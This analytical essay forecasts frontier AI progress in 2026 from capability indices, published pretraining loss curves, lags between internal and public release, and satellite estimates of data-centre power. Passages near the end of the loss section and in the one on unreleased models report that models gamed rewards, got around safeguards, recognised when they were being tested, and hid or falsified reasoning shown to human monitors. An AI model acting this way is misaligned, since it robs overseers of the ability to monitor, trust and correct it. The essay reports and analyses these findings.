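The shape of a capability trend depends on the scale used to measure it. A gain of five points on Epoch AI's index corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task that models could complete, as measured by METR. If the same is true of Anthropic's index, Mythos Preview's lead of 5.8 points means it can complete tasks about 2.2 times as long. Steady progress of 13.6 points a year would double task length every 4.4 months, so a chart in hours would curve sharply upwards even if the index rose in a straight line.

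The break in Anthropic's trend still has some meaning despite this objection. Stretching the scale smoothly would not turn a sudden change of slope into a steady line, and Mythos Preview would still score higher than every earlier Claude model. But it could change the estimate that the model came five months early, because that estimate assumes the old trend would have stayed straight on this particular index.

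## The loss curves OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026

Pretraining loss doesn't depend on a choice of benchmarks, as a capability index does, so a company's record of losses is a useful second check on whether its progress has sped up. Laboratories used to keep these records secret, but OpenAI published its own on 22 November 2026, and Anthropic followed on 4 December. Both curves show losses that the companies had already measured, so readers can use them to see how far off a simple trend line would have been, but not to judge how good the companies' own forecasts were.

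### OpenAI's 13 models

OpenAI tested 13 models, from GPT-3.5 to one it had not released, on the same held-out set of its own code. overfeed.news gives rounded figures for the two oldest models, and 机器之心 gives the others in this selection:

| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
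| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.732 |

Mowshowitz dates the end of the long flat stretch to GPT-5.3.

Loss fell by about 0.15 per token from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra. This difference adds up over many tokens, so the newer model gives a typical 100-token stretch of OpenAI's code about three million times as much probability as GPT-4 did.

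### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan published Anthropic's losses in reply to Pachocki. They start at 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023, then fall to 0.295 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.279 for three Sonnet models in a row, the last of them in February 2025. Claude Mythos Preview reached 0.250 in April 2026. For the later models, 机器之心 also lists scores on Anthropic's capability index:

| Model | Date in 2026 | Loss | AECI |
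|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| First internal model | August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Second internal model | September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Third internal model | November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Models with lower losses mostly score higher, but the first internal model has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 and a slightly lower score.

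Anthropic's lowest loss is less than a third of OpenAI's, but that doesn't mean its model is better. Each company measured loss on its own code, and some code is easier to predict. The companies also split text into tokens differently. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word. Loss is the average penalty per token, so if a model's penalties on a line of code add up to 9, its loss is 0.9 when the line contains 10 tokens and 0.45 when it contains 20, even though the model predicted the line equally well. If the two companies' models are equally good, token length could explain the whole gap only if Anthropic used more than three times as many tokens for the same text, so differences in the code probably matter too.

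Both problems have solutions. Companies could report loss per byte of text instead of per token, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could fairly easily build a single test set for all companies (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). Until then, only the slopes of the curves are comparable, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). But the slopes also depend on how text is divided into tokens, because splitting the same text into twice as many tokens halves both the loss per token and the slope. The safest comparison is between a company's curve and its own earlier curves.

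Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and by about 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview to the November model. The rate roughly doubled, but this comparison somewhat exaggerates the change because the November model had not yet gone through the usual wait before release.

The curve doesn't settle the argument over whether Mythos Preview was a jump, because the answer depends on which earlier model the trend line is drawn through. A straight line from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended to April 2026, gives a loss of 0.258. Mythos Preview's loss of 0.250 would be five or six months ahead of that line, much like its index score. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already reached the same loss as Claude 3.7 Sonnet eight months earlier. A line drawn through Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead gives 0.229, which would put Mythos Preview about nine months behind.

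### How far the old trend missed

The change in OpenAI's losses is much clearer. Cotra and Denain, with their METR colleague Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The first line falls by about 0.022 a year and the second by about 0.156, so the second is 7.1 times as steep. The ratio depends on how the lines are fitted. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR now says the loss has been falling four to ten times faster.

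Suppose that a forecaster in March 2023 had known both GPT-4's loss and the old slope, and wanted to predict OpenAI's best model in November 2026:

1. From March 2023 to November 2026 is 3.67 years.
2. At 0.022 a year, the loss should fall by 3.67 × 0.022 = 0.081.
3. Subtracting that from GPT-4's 0.91 gives a forecast of about 0.83.

GPT-6.2 Astra's loss was 0.761, and the internal model's was 0.732. At the old rate, OpenAI would have taken another three years to reach the first figure and more than four to reach the second.

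This example favors the old trend, because most of the fall in loss before 2026 came in the single step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. From GPT-4 to o3, the loss fell by only 0.004 a year. Extending that slower trend from o3 would have given a prediction of about 0.90 for November 2026 and doubled the error for GPT-6.2 Astra.

METR left the internal model out of its fit, which was sensible because OpenAI's chart dates released models by when they were released and the internal model by when it was evaluated. The internal model's loss is 0.029 lower than GPT-6.2 Astra's, which is about two months of progress at the new rate. If OpenAI releases the model in late January 2027, it will be close to METR's line, so its low loss isn't evidence of a second acceleration.

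OpenAI's staff could have known about the change about a year before the public did. Outsiders estimate that the largest pretraining runs take three to four months, and a model needs further training and testing after that, so the models behind the February bend were probably in pretraining by the autumn of 2025. If OpenAI extrapolated from small runs, as it had for GPT-4, its engineers would have expected an unusually low loss at about that time and could have confirmed it around the end of the year. The public got the figures in November 2026.

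People who worked on the new training recipe may have had the advantage even earlier, since small runs would have shown them its benefits before anyone started a large one. But OpenAI has not published a forecast for any of these models, so the size of the improvement may have surprised its staff too.

### Explanations for the faster fall

OpenAI may have resumed scaling after a long delay, found better training methods, had help from AI, or measured the losses in a misleading way. More than one of these explanations may be true.

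gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that public information already accounts for most of the bend. It was widely understood that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model called Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. From the timing of one of OpenAI's mathematical results, gw infers that GPT-6.2 followed Spud by five or six months. That left enough time for another large pretraining run. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and used computing power it had not previously been able to exploit.

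Averaging over the delay makes the acceleration look much smaller. If OpenAI's loss had fallen steadily from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, it would have fallen by about 0.041 a year, roughly twice METR's old rate and a quarter of the new one. Anthropic's curve also supports gw. METR suggests that Anthropic's bend may be less clear partly because its loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was relatively flat. Anthropic should therefore have had less catching up to do.

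gw calls this the null hypothesis, the one that other explanations have to beat, and that seems right for the start of the bend. It is less convincing as a claim that outsiders could have forecast what followed. In March, someone who took Brockman at his word could have expected a better pretrained model than the old trend implied. They had no way to turn "two years of research" into a loss, and OpenAI's earlier losses were still secret. GPT-5.5 had only matched GPT-4.5, so most of the fall to 0.761 came later, and gw needs several successive scale-ups to explain it.

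Larger training runs alone probably don't explain the drop in loss from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. The steps to GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, each nominally a tenfold increase in compute, lowered the loss by about 0.08 and 0.034 respectively. The step to Astra lowered it by a further 0.115, which would take about 27 times as much compute at the first rate and about 2,400 times as much at the second. These multiples are very rough, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the compute and GPT-4.5 may have been a weak run. But returns to compute normally shrink, so some of the improvement must have come from better methods or data unless OpenAI increased compute enormously in under two years. Kaplan credits algorithms more than compute for recent progress in general.

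Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute, which would help to separate these explanations. If scale were responsible, old and new models would fall on the same curve. If OpenAI had found better methods, newer models would have lower losses than older ones trained with the same compute. OpenAI's staff presumably have the data to draw this chart, but outsiders have to infer the answer from remarks about Spud.

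AI help with research is a poor explanation for the start of the acceleration, because a model released early in 2026 relied mostly on research from 2025 or before, when AI assistants were weaker. AI help could explain more of the later fall in loss. In overfeed.news's summary of his post, Pachocki mentions a model with a loss of about 0.76 producing groundbreaking mathematics, then says that "a similar avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. If he means advances made by AI, they mostly haven't happened yet.

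The fourth possibility is that the bend is partly an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but reports that Toby Ord worries about it and that OpenAI admits its held-out set is small. A small set makes each loss less certain, but it is less likely to produce a run of falling losses, because every model is tested on the same text and unusually easy or hard passages affect them all.

The change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o could also have hidden earlier progress, if OpenAI's figures don't correct for it. If the new tokens were longer, so that the same code contained 5% fewer of them, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would equal 0.859 in GPT-4's tokens. The apparently flat stretch would then have been a fall of about 0.05, which would make the old trend steeper and the bend smaller. This wouldn't explain the fall from about 0.90 to 0.76, unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again.

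Ord also objects that recent models train on more code, so a test on code may overstate their general improvement. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested a version of this concern on 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured the loss of their pretrained versions on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, using only text written after the models' training data ended and correcting for token length. The losses on the three were strongly correlated, and his main results hardly depended on which he used. This makes Ord's objection less worrying, but Ivanov could not test OpenAI's models. If OpenAI greatly increased the share of code in its training data in 2026, its models' loss on code could have fallen faster than their loss on other text.

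### Why capability indices did not bend

The faster fall in loss had surprisingly little effect on measured capabilities. METR found no break in early 2026 in either Epoch AI's index or its own, the METR Capability Index (MCI). Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the break in the Epoch AI index to April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was almost flat.

On 5 December, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich published a research note with a possible explanation. They suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which loss doesn't measure. One model may gain a lot from writing 50,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, while another drifts off topic or repeats itself. Both capability indices let models write at length, so getting better at this raises their scores without lowering their loss.

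OpenAI's models have improved in these two respects at different times. From GPT-4o to o3, Anthropic's index rose by 22 points, or about 24 a year, while the loss barely moved, so better use of output tokens could explain much of the gain. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the index rose by another 27 points, or about 17 a year, while the loss fell by 0.141. If better pretraining became the main source of improvement just as gains from longer reasoning slowed, the index could have kept rising fairly steadily while the loss curve bent downward.

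This fits the figures only if the second source of progress slowed by roughly as much as the first sped up, which would be a coincidence. A company might produce such a trade-off by moving chips and researchers from RL to pretraining. METR presents the note as a hypothesis and says that its notes get less review than its research reports.

Ivanov's open models provide some independent support for the idea that capability has at least two sources. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's index score from its loss and its release date:

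index score = a + b · L + c · t

Here L is the loss of the pretrained model, t is the release date of the finished model in years, and a, b and c are constants. The estimate of c was 6.9, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0, so a model released a year after another with the same loss should score about seven points higher. The open frontier rose by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that rate was possible without any improvement in loss. But c includes every improvement made after pretraining, not only better use of long answers, and Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to closed models.

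METR could test its explanation by running every OpenAI model on the same benchmarks with a strict limit on output tokens. If the note is right, scores under that limit should stay fairly flat through 2025 and then rise steeply in 2026. If they rise steadily instead, something else must explain the difference, such as an index that is too coarse to show the effects of better pretraining.

Whatever the explanation, an OpenAI employee who learned in January that loss was about to fall seven times faster might reasonably have expected the capability index to speed up too. That forecast would have been less accurate than one an outsider could have made by extending the public index.

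### Pachocki's forecast

In a passage Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki uses the loss curve to forecast "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He adds that he doesn't know what those capabilities will be, and that OpenAI may not be testing for them yet.

He gave a range of losses but no date, and the date depends heavily on which of METR's slopes continues:

| Starting point in November 2026 | At 0.156 a year | At 0.022 a year |
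|---|---|---|
| Internal model (0.732) | February to March 2027 | May 2028 to April 2029 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (0.761) | April to May 2027 | August 2029 to July 2030 |

The first row is roughly when OpenAI's staff would have such a model, and the second is when the public would. If gw is right that OpenAI was working through a backlog, the fast rate may not last. Companies may also slow down deliberately. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

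Even the range is uncertain because the irreducible loss is unknown. According to Larsen and colleagues, Pachocki lists this as one of four difficulties with using loss as a common measure. If the irreducible loss on OpenAI's code is 0.40, going from 0.76 to 0.69 removes about a fifth of the loss above that floor. If it is 0.65, the same step removes almost two-thirds and would be far harder. OpenAI can estimate the floor from its small runs, but outsiders have only the published points.

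Pachocki relies on loss because surprising new abilities have mainly come from better compression. A single loss figure reflects how well a model has learned a broad range of patterns, including ones that no benchmark covers. Loss also saturates more slowly than benchmarks do, and developers can measure it before RL. A sudden fall in loss is a reason to look harder for abilities that nobody has thought to test, even if it doesn't indicate where to look.

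The warning gives little detail. "Transformative" has no agreed meaning, so almost any impressive result from a model with a loss of 0.69 could count as a success. If the next such model produced nothing new, defenders could say the right tests didn't exist yet. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which points on OpenAI's loss scale.

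Yudkowsky's remark is hard to refute, but it goes slightly beyond the evidence. Outsiders could not have made such predictions because they hadn't seen the scale, and OpenAI's staff may have made some privately. OpenAI forecast both GPT-4's loss and its coding performance, which came close to predicting an ability at a given loss, but only for programs that smaller models could already sometimes write. Nobody has produced a public forecast from before GPT-6.2 Astra that a model would be able to do research-level mathematics at a loss of about 0.76.

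Abilities also probably don't have fixed positions on the loss scale. RL helped make those mathematical results possible, and a model with the same loss but the RL methods of 2024 might not have produced them. Larsen and colleagues think that further RL may be enough to turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. If they are right, the next transformative ability could arrive well before anyone reaches a loss of 0.70.

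Part of Pachocki's forecast is easier to check because it describes specific trends that researchers can measure and extrapolate, rather than an ability that no one has named. He expects current methods of auditing models for dangerous behaviour to keep getting less reliable, and models to get better at noticing when someone is testing or training them. Some evidence already supports this. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI found models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning as loss falls, which leaves less for a monitor to read. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become somewhat harder to read.

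Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent tool for research and forecasting. He disagrees with Pachocki mainly about using it to set limits. Pachocki proposed that companies agree not to go below a certain loss until they can better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan's first objection is that such a limit would not account for gains from RL, which is also why loss was a poor guide to o1.

His second objection is that companies could easily make their losses look worse. Near the end of pretraining, engineers usually shrink each update to the model, which lowers the final loss. They could raise it by changing that schedule, adding other training goals or testing the model on text in an unfamiliar format, and the finished product might be just as good after RL. Customers don't pay for low loss, so this would cost a company almost nothing. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues,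 a model that never writes the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would have an infinite loss on any text containing a Z because it gives the correct token a probability of zero.

Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with much heavier RL, which he thinks could be more dangerous. Misaligned behaviour fell as the pretrained models got stronger in Anthropic's automated audits of four models with similar later training, from a score of 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2. Kaplan concedes that this evidence is weak because Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising that it was being tested.

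The objection about manipulation matters for forecasters too. Companies had little reason to inflate the losses they published in 2026, since no limit depended on them. If they adopt Pachocki's proposal, later losses could reflect efforts to stay above the limit as well as model quality. Outsiders would need auditors with access to the training data and code to tell the difference.

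## Models in use inside a laboratory before release

The lowest losses that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 came from models that the public couldn't use. Employees didn't need to forecast how those models would perform, because they could try them. This access may explain most of employees' advantage in predicting the next release. If so, the advantage should last only as long as the model stays private.

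### How long models stay private

The release lag is the time between a model's first wide use inside a laboratory and its public release. Companies rarely publish the date of first wide internal use, so researchers elsewhere often use the date when outside testers got access, which makes the lag look shorter than it was. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects such dates from OpenAI's system cards. In August 2022, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4, and from early March 2024 it gave testers unfinished versions of GPT-4o.

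| Model | In use inside the company | Public release | Lag in months | Source for the first date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | By August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | About 7 | OpenAI |
| GPT-4o | By early March 2024 | 13 May 2024 | At least 2 | OpenAI |
| GPT-4.5 | September 2024 | 27 February 2025 | About 5 | Aragon Research |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | By July 2025 | Unclear | Unknown | OpenAI |
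| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 9 June 2026, as Claude Fable 5 | 3.5 | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | By 23 September 2026 | By 9 November 2026 | About 1.5 | METR |
| Anthropic's "Model 4" | Late September 2026 | Apparently not by 4 December 2026 | More than 2 | METR |

The olympiad model is the hardest to match to a released product. In July 2025, within days of the International Mathematical Olympiad, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the contest's six problems, enough for a gold medal. The company said it would not release anything that strong at mathematics for several months, and it doesn't appear to have said which later product the model became.

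Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) dates the first internal use of Claude Mythos Preview to 24 February, after a review of its alignment. Anthropic published the model's scores six weeks later, on 7 April, but gave access only to selected partners. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards* (2026) dates the wider launch to 9 June, when Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 went to a few trusted partners without those safeguards. Staff could therefore use a model of this class three and a half months before the public could, but they knew its scores only six weeks before the public did. Because Fable 5 was a new model, the time between its own first internal use and its release was probably shorter.

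The last two rows come from METR's November assessment of Anthropic, which gave unreleased models code names. METR dated these models by "the date most Anthropic employees could use them", as quoted in Jacob Brinton's LessWrong post *If it's not safe for the public*. A small team may have had access to each model earlier.

METR (2026) later identified the snapshot it had called Model 3 Early as Claude Mythos 5.2. Its observations on that model date from 23 September, and it published them on 9 November. These dates give only a rough estimate of the lag between internal use and release, because staff may have had the model before METR did and Anthropic may have released it some days before METR's post. Model 4 came into wide use in late September. Kaplan's chart of 4 December still includes an unreleased model from September, probably Model 4.

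### Converting months into index points

A lag in months becomes a gap in capability once it is multiplied by the pace of progress:

gap in points = points gained per year × lag in months / 12

Brinton compared Anthropic's best internal model with its best public one on METR's chart for every day from late February to late September 2026. The average gap was about 5 points on Anthropic's index. Under other assumptions, the average ranged from 4.5 to 5.4 points, and the highest figure allows for a period when Anthropic had withdrawn Fable.

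Five points is about 4.4 months of progress at the slope of Anthropic's older trend, 13.6 points a year, and about 2 months at METR's recent slope of about 29 points a year. The shorter figure is the better reading of Brinton's result, because METR thinks progress sped up before his period began.

| Lag | Gap at 13.6 points a year | Gap at 29 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 2 months | 2.3 | 4.8 |
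| 3.5 months | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| 7 months | 7.9 | 16.9 |

The gap between internal and public models swings widely around its average. Suppose a company finishes a model every three months, each 7.25 points better than the last, and always releases each one two months later. Staff are then 7.25 points ahead of the public for two months out of every three and level for the third, so the gap averages 4.8 points, although it is never that size.

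The table also shows why a constant lag can produce a growing gap. If a company always releases models three months after its staff get them, the gap is 3.75 points when progress runs at 15 points a year and 7.25 when it runs at 29. The gap grows only while progress is speeding up, so fast progress at a steady rate leaves it wide but constant.

When the pace of progress changes suddenly, the gap between internal and public models takes one full lag to reach its new size. In this example, the public keeps receiving models from the slow period for three months after the change, so an outsider's chart looks the same as before. Staff see the first evidence of an acceleration three months before outsiders do, which could matter more to a forecaster than knowing any one score.

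The lag between internal use and release can also distort a trend line. Suppose a company releases two models a year apart, the second scores 20 points higher than the first, and the second was in internal use for two months before its release. A researcher who dates the first model by its release and the second by the start of its internal use will see a gain of 20 points in ten months, a rate of 24 a year instead of 20. METR estimated Anthropic's speed-up at 1.9 with internal models included, while Anthropic had earlier reported 1.7. If METR dated the public models by release, this kind of mismatch could explain some of the difference.

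### Estimates of the current gap

Estimates of the gap between Anthropic's internal and public models range from a few weeks to several months, partly because they describe different kinds of model. The shortest estimate is dprkay's. On METR's chart, the internal snapshots Model 2 and Model 3 Early share dates with public models and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at 29 points a year. dprkay guessed from the shared dates that the internal and public versions came from the same pretrained model. The small gaps fit that guess, since one would expect updates to a model to differ only slightly.

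New, larger base models have taken longer to release. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay written about four months after Mythos Preview's first internal use, gave the wait as "4 months and counting". The table's figure is 3.5 months because, unlike the essay, it counts Fable 5's launch as the end of the wait. The essay also mentions that the US government had put export controls on Fable.

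Figures that Anthropic and OpenAI published in late 2026 suggest that their best internal models were two to three months ahead of their released models. Anthropic's best internal model in November scored 6.9 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2, a lead of nearly three months at the recent pace of improvement. The difference in loss between OpenAI's best internal model and GPT-6.2 Astra was equivalent to about two months of progress.

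Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, an Axios report of 24 November, describes the gap in stronger terms. Her sources said that both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. At the rough rate of five points per doubling of task length, a model with a 6.9-point lead can complete tasks about 2.6 times as long. Some people would call that far more powerful, though it is only a few months of progress. The sources may also have meant newer models than those on the published charts.

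Index scores could understate what staff can do with a model, since companies can also run it with far more compute than customers use. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough figure of 10,000 times as much. Employees may therefore get results that customers could not reproduce even with the same model.

### What reaches the public before release

Outside evaluators also get early access, but usually only briefly. METR received o1-preview on 3 September 2024, nine days before its release. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten working days of access with the model's reasoning visible. Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview a staff member.

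METR's evaluations of unreleased models give the public limited advance notice, because its conclusions normally appear with the company's own documents. METR had concluded by 23 September that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but it did not publish this until 9 November, after Anthropic had reviewed and edited the text. During those weeks, the evaluators, like Anthropic's employees, knew about a model that the public did not.

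METR's broader assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November, gave the public more information. It included Model 4, an unreleased model that most employees had been able to use for only about six weeks. A month later, Kaplan published the score of a model dated November. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, had already discussed unreleased models and assessed one called Model 2. Within five or six weeks, anyone following these documents could know roughly how strong Anthropic's private models were, even when the wait to use them was longer.

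What outsiders can learn about a model before release depends on the company's willingness to publish. Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. OpenAI published its internal model's loss, but that loss is a poor guide to what the model can do.

Leaks fill some of the gaps. Press reports of GPT-4.5's modest gains appeared more than three months before OpenAI released it. Companies also announce some results from unreleased models. Mills points out that a mathematician at Anthropic used a research version of Claude for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. By late November, newspaper readers could tell that both companies had private models that were very strong at mathematics. But these announcements leave out failures, so it is hard to forecast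 an average score from them.

Staff also talk about progress inside the laboratory. Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's findings surprised anyone, because people with inside information had been saying loudly and publicly that progress was fast. He has a point, but these statements were harder for outsiders to act on than he implies. Employees of a company that sells AI have reasons to praise its progress, and before METR's report the public had little evidence to help them tell honest warnings from enthusiasm.

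### What staff learn from early use

Employees with early access to the next model mostly don't need to forecast its performance. They can look up its score, while someone extending Epoch AI's public trend gets a 90% interval about ten points wide for the next record-setting model. The score is an uncertain measure of ability, but employees know roughly what number the company will report.

Employees who know a model well may still get its release date wrong, because that knowledge is little help in predicting government decisions about release. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, the US government delayed Fable through export controls and restricted the public release of GPT-5.6.

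It also takes time to find out what a model can do. After testing Mythos 5.2 and questioning Anthropic about it, METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but said this was uncertain. Some early claims by Anthropic staff about what Mythos Preview had achieved did not hold up when checked.

Staff use of a model before release provides less evidence about the next model than about the one in use, but it does add a point to the trend line. Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic's unreleased models are evidence against reading Mythos Preview as a single jump, so private models can change what people should expect next. However, those models raised the estimated speed-up only slightly.

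Staff also learn how much the new model speeds up their work. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote on 5 September that before its general release, Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage". *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes him as saying that productivity had jumped so much that the company moved some plans forward by six months. By mid-August, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation were working 3.1 days for every day worked by a person.

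An employee who saw this happening in the summer had a reason to expect the next model sooner than the old trend implied, but a weaker one than it sounds. Sottiaux was describing what OpenAI would present at its developer conference, so his six months refer to products and not necessarily to new models. He was also promoting a product his company sells. And, as Anthropic argued about Mythos Preview, when researchers work faster, overall progress speeds up by much less.

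Laboratory staff's advantage in predicting the next release probably comes mostly from using the model early. Early access helps much less with later models, because staff can't try out a model that nobody has trained. A two-month head start covers most of a three-month forecast but only a small part of a two-year one. To forecast later models, staff have to rely on small training runs, knowledge of new methods and compute plans.

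### Models that companies may never release

All of this assumes that the public eventually gets the models. Mills reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believe that some internal models can be released safely. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates told her that RL had made models better at gaming their rewards, sometimes by getting around safeguards, and that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote misleading versions of it for human monitors. Some insiders think these problems are fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

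The report is good evidence that staff are having this argument, but it doesn't show how many employees hold each view. Neither company has adopted a policy of keeping its best models private. OpenAI told Axios that it had new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

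If companies stopped releasing their strongest models, insiders' advantage over outsiders would no longer be temporary. A trend fitted to public models would describe only what customers could buy, and could level off while private models kept improving. Outsiders would depend on whatever scores the companies chose to disclose.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap between internal and released models to grow even without such a decision. As progress speeds up, the same delay produces a larger gap in points, and he thinks the delay will also lengthen. To release a model, a company has to build safeguards and interfaces, arrange secure hosting with cloud partners, involve its lawyers and train the model for tasks such as designing slides. None of this helps a laboratory whose main aim is to build the next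 model. Patel also thinks companies may come to fear a public or government backlash against each stronger release.

Some evidence goes against the second half of this argument. The lags in the table were longest for GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, and about 1.5 months for Mythos 5.2. But the models differ too much for these lags to establish a trend, and Model 4 was still unreleased after more than two months. Competition also gives companies a reason to release quickly, since a rival may launch an equally good model while they wait.

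Patel proposes forbidding a company from using a model to build its successor until the public has been able to use that model for at least 90 days. This would amend a proposal by Anthropic's Amodei that laboratories wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a newly trained model to develop a better one. Brinton had suggested a similar rule a week earlier, and *Beware delaying public deployment* favoured one in the summer for models that are nearly able to automate AI research.

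Patel answers the objection that some models may be too dangerous to release by arguing that a company that can't trust a model with the public has even less reason to trust it with building a more powerful one. This is persuasive when the danger is that the model itself will misbehave, but weaker when the danger is misuse by customers, because a company can choose and watch its own employees. *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that holding models back probably reduces misuse in the short term, but considers a badly aligned model working on its own successor a greater danger.

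The rule would remove much of the advantage that staff get from early use. Progress of 29 points a year amounts to about 7 points in 90 days, so the public would have each model during a substantial amount of progress before it could be used to help build another. Staff would still see the test results first, because Patel would let companies take time to add safeguards before release. He would also let companies make the public version refuse to do advanced AI research, so that foreign competitors could not use it to catch up. Outsiders could not then test the model's ability to do that research, which matters most for predicting how quickly the next model will arrive.

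## Next year's computing clusters: what is public and what is private

Compute plans help with forecasts beyond the next release. Staff know which chips their company has ordered and when they should arrive. Outsiders can still estimate next year's clusters fairly well, because large data centres are visible for months before they open and investors demand to know what they cost. Outsiders have much more trouble finding out how a company will use those clusters.

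### Estimating a data centre from above

Epoch AI keeps a public database of large AI data centres, which it finds through company announcements, news reports and satellite images. According to Epoch AI, an AI data centre, unlike a warehouse, has rows of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation.

The cooling units are the most useful clue. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the number and size of the fans indicate how much power a building can use. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and its model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit document for the site implied almost exactly the same figure. From cooling capacity, the researchers estimate IT power, the power available to the computing equipment, and then the number of chips:

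chips = IT power / (power per chip × overhead)

One of Nvidia's GB200 chips needs about 2,090 watts, including overhead for the other equipment it needs, such as memory and networking, so 100 MW of IT power can run about 48,000 of them. Epoch AI usually has to infer the type of chip from what the company has been buying.

Permits help where satellite images are unclear. Backup diesel generators need air quality permits because they pollute, and their combined capacity often matches the site's peak power. But official records can lag behind construction. According to Cleanview, campaign groups that sued in April 2026 over gas turbines at xAI's site in Southaven, Mississippi, believed there were 33. The state regulator later confirmed 46, and Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May.

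Images can also correct a company's own statements. When Elon Musk announced that xAI's Colossus 2 had reached 1,000 MW, Epoch AI's researchers published a satellite image showing only enough cooling for 350 MW, as reported in 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. The site has since grown to an estimated 946 MW, and in November 2026 it was second on the list in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). About 80% of the time, Epoch AI expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which gives these ranges:

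| Data centre | Estimated IT power | Within a factor of 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 741 to 1,452 MW |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 676 to 1,324 MW |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 589 to 1,154 MW |

The range for Colossus 2 is probably too wide, because xAI disclosed the types and numbers of its chips, according to *Largest AI Data Center*. The order in which sites will reach 1,000 MW is still uncertain. *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch AI expects New Carlisle to get there first, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranks it fourth.

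Epoch AI's first power estimate for one Microsoft building in Wisconsin was 1,500 MW, which was implausible for its size, because the researchers had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious outdoor fans to estimate from. Epoch AI's database covers only about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%.

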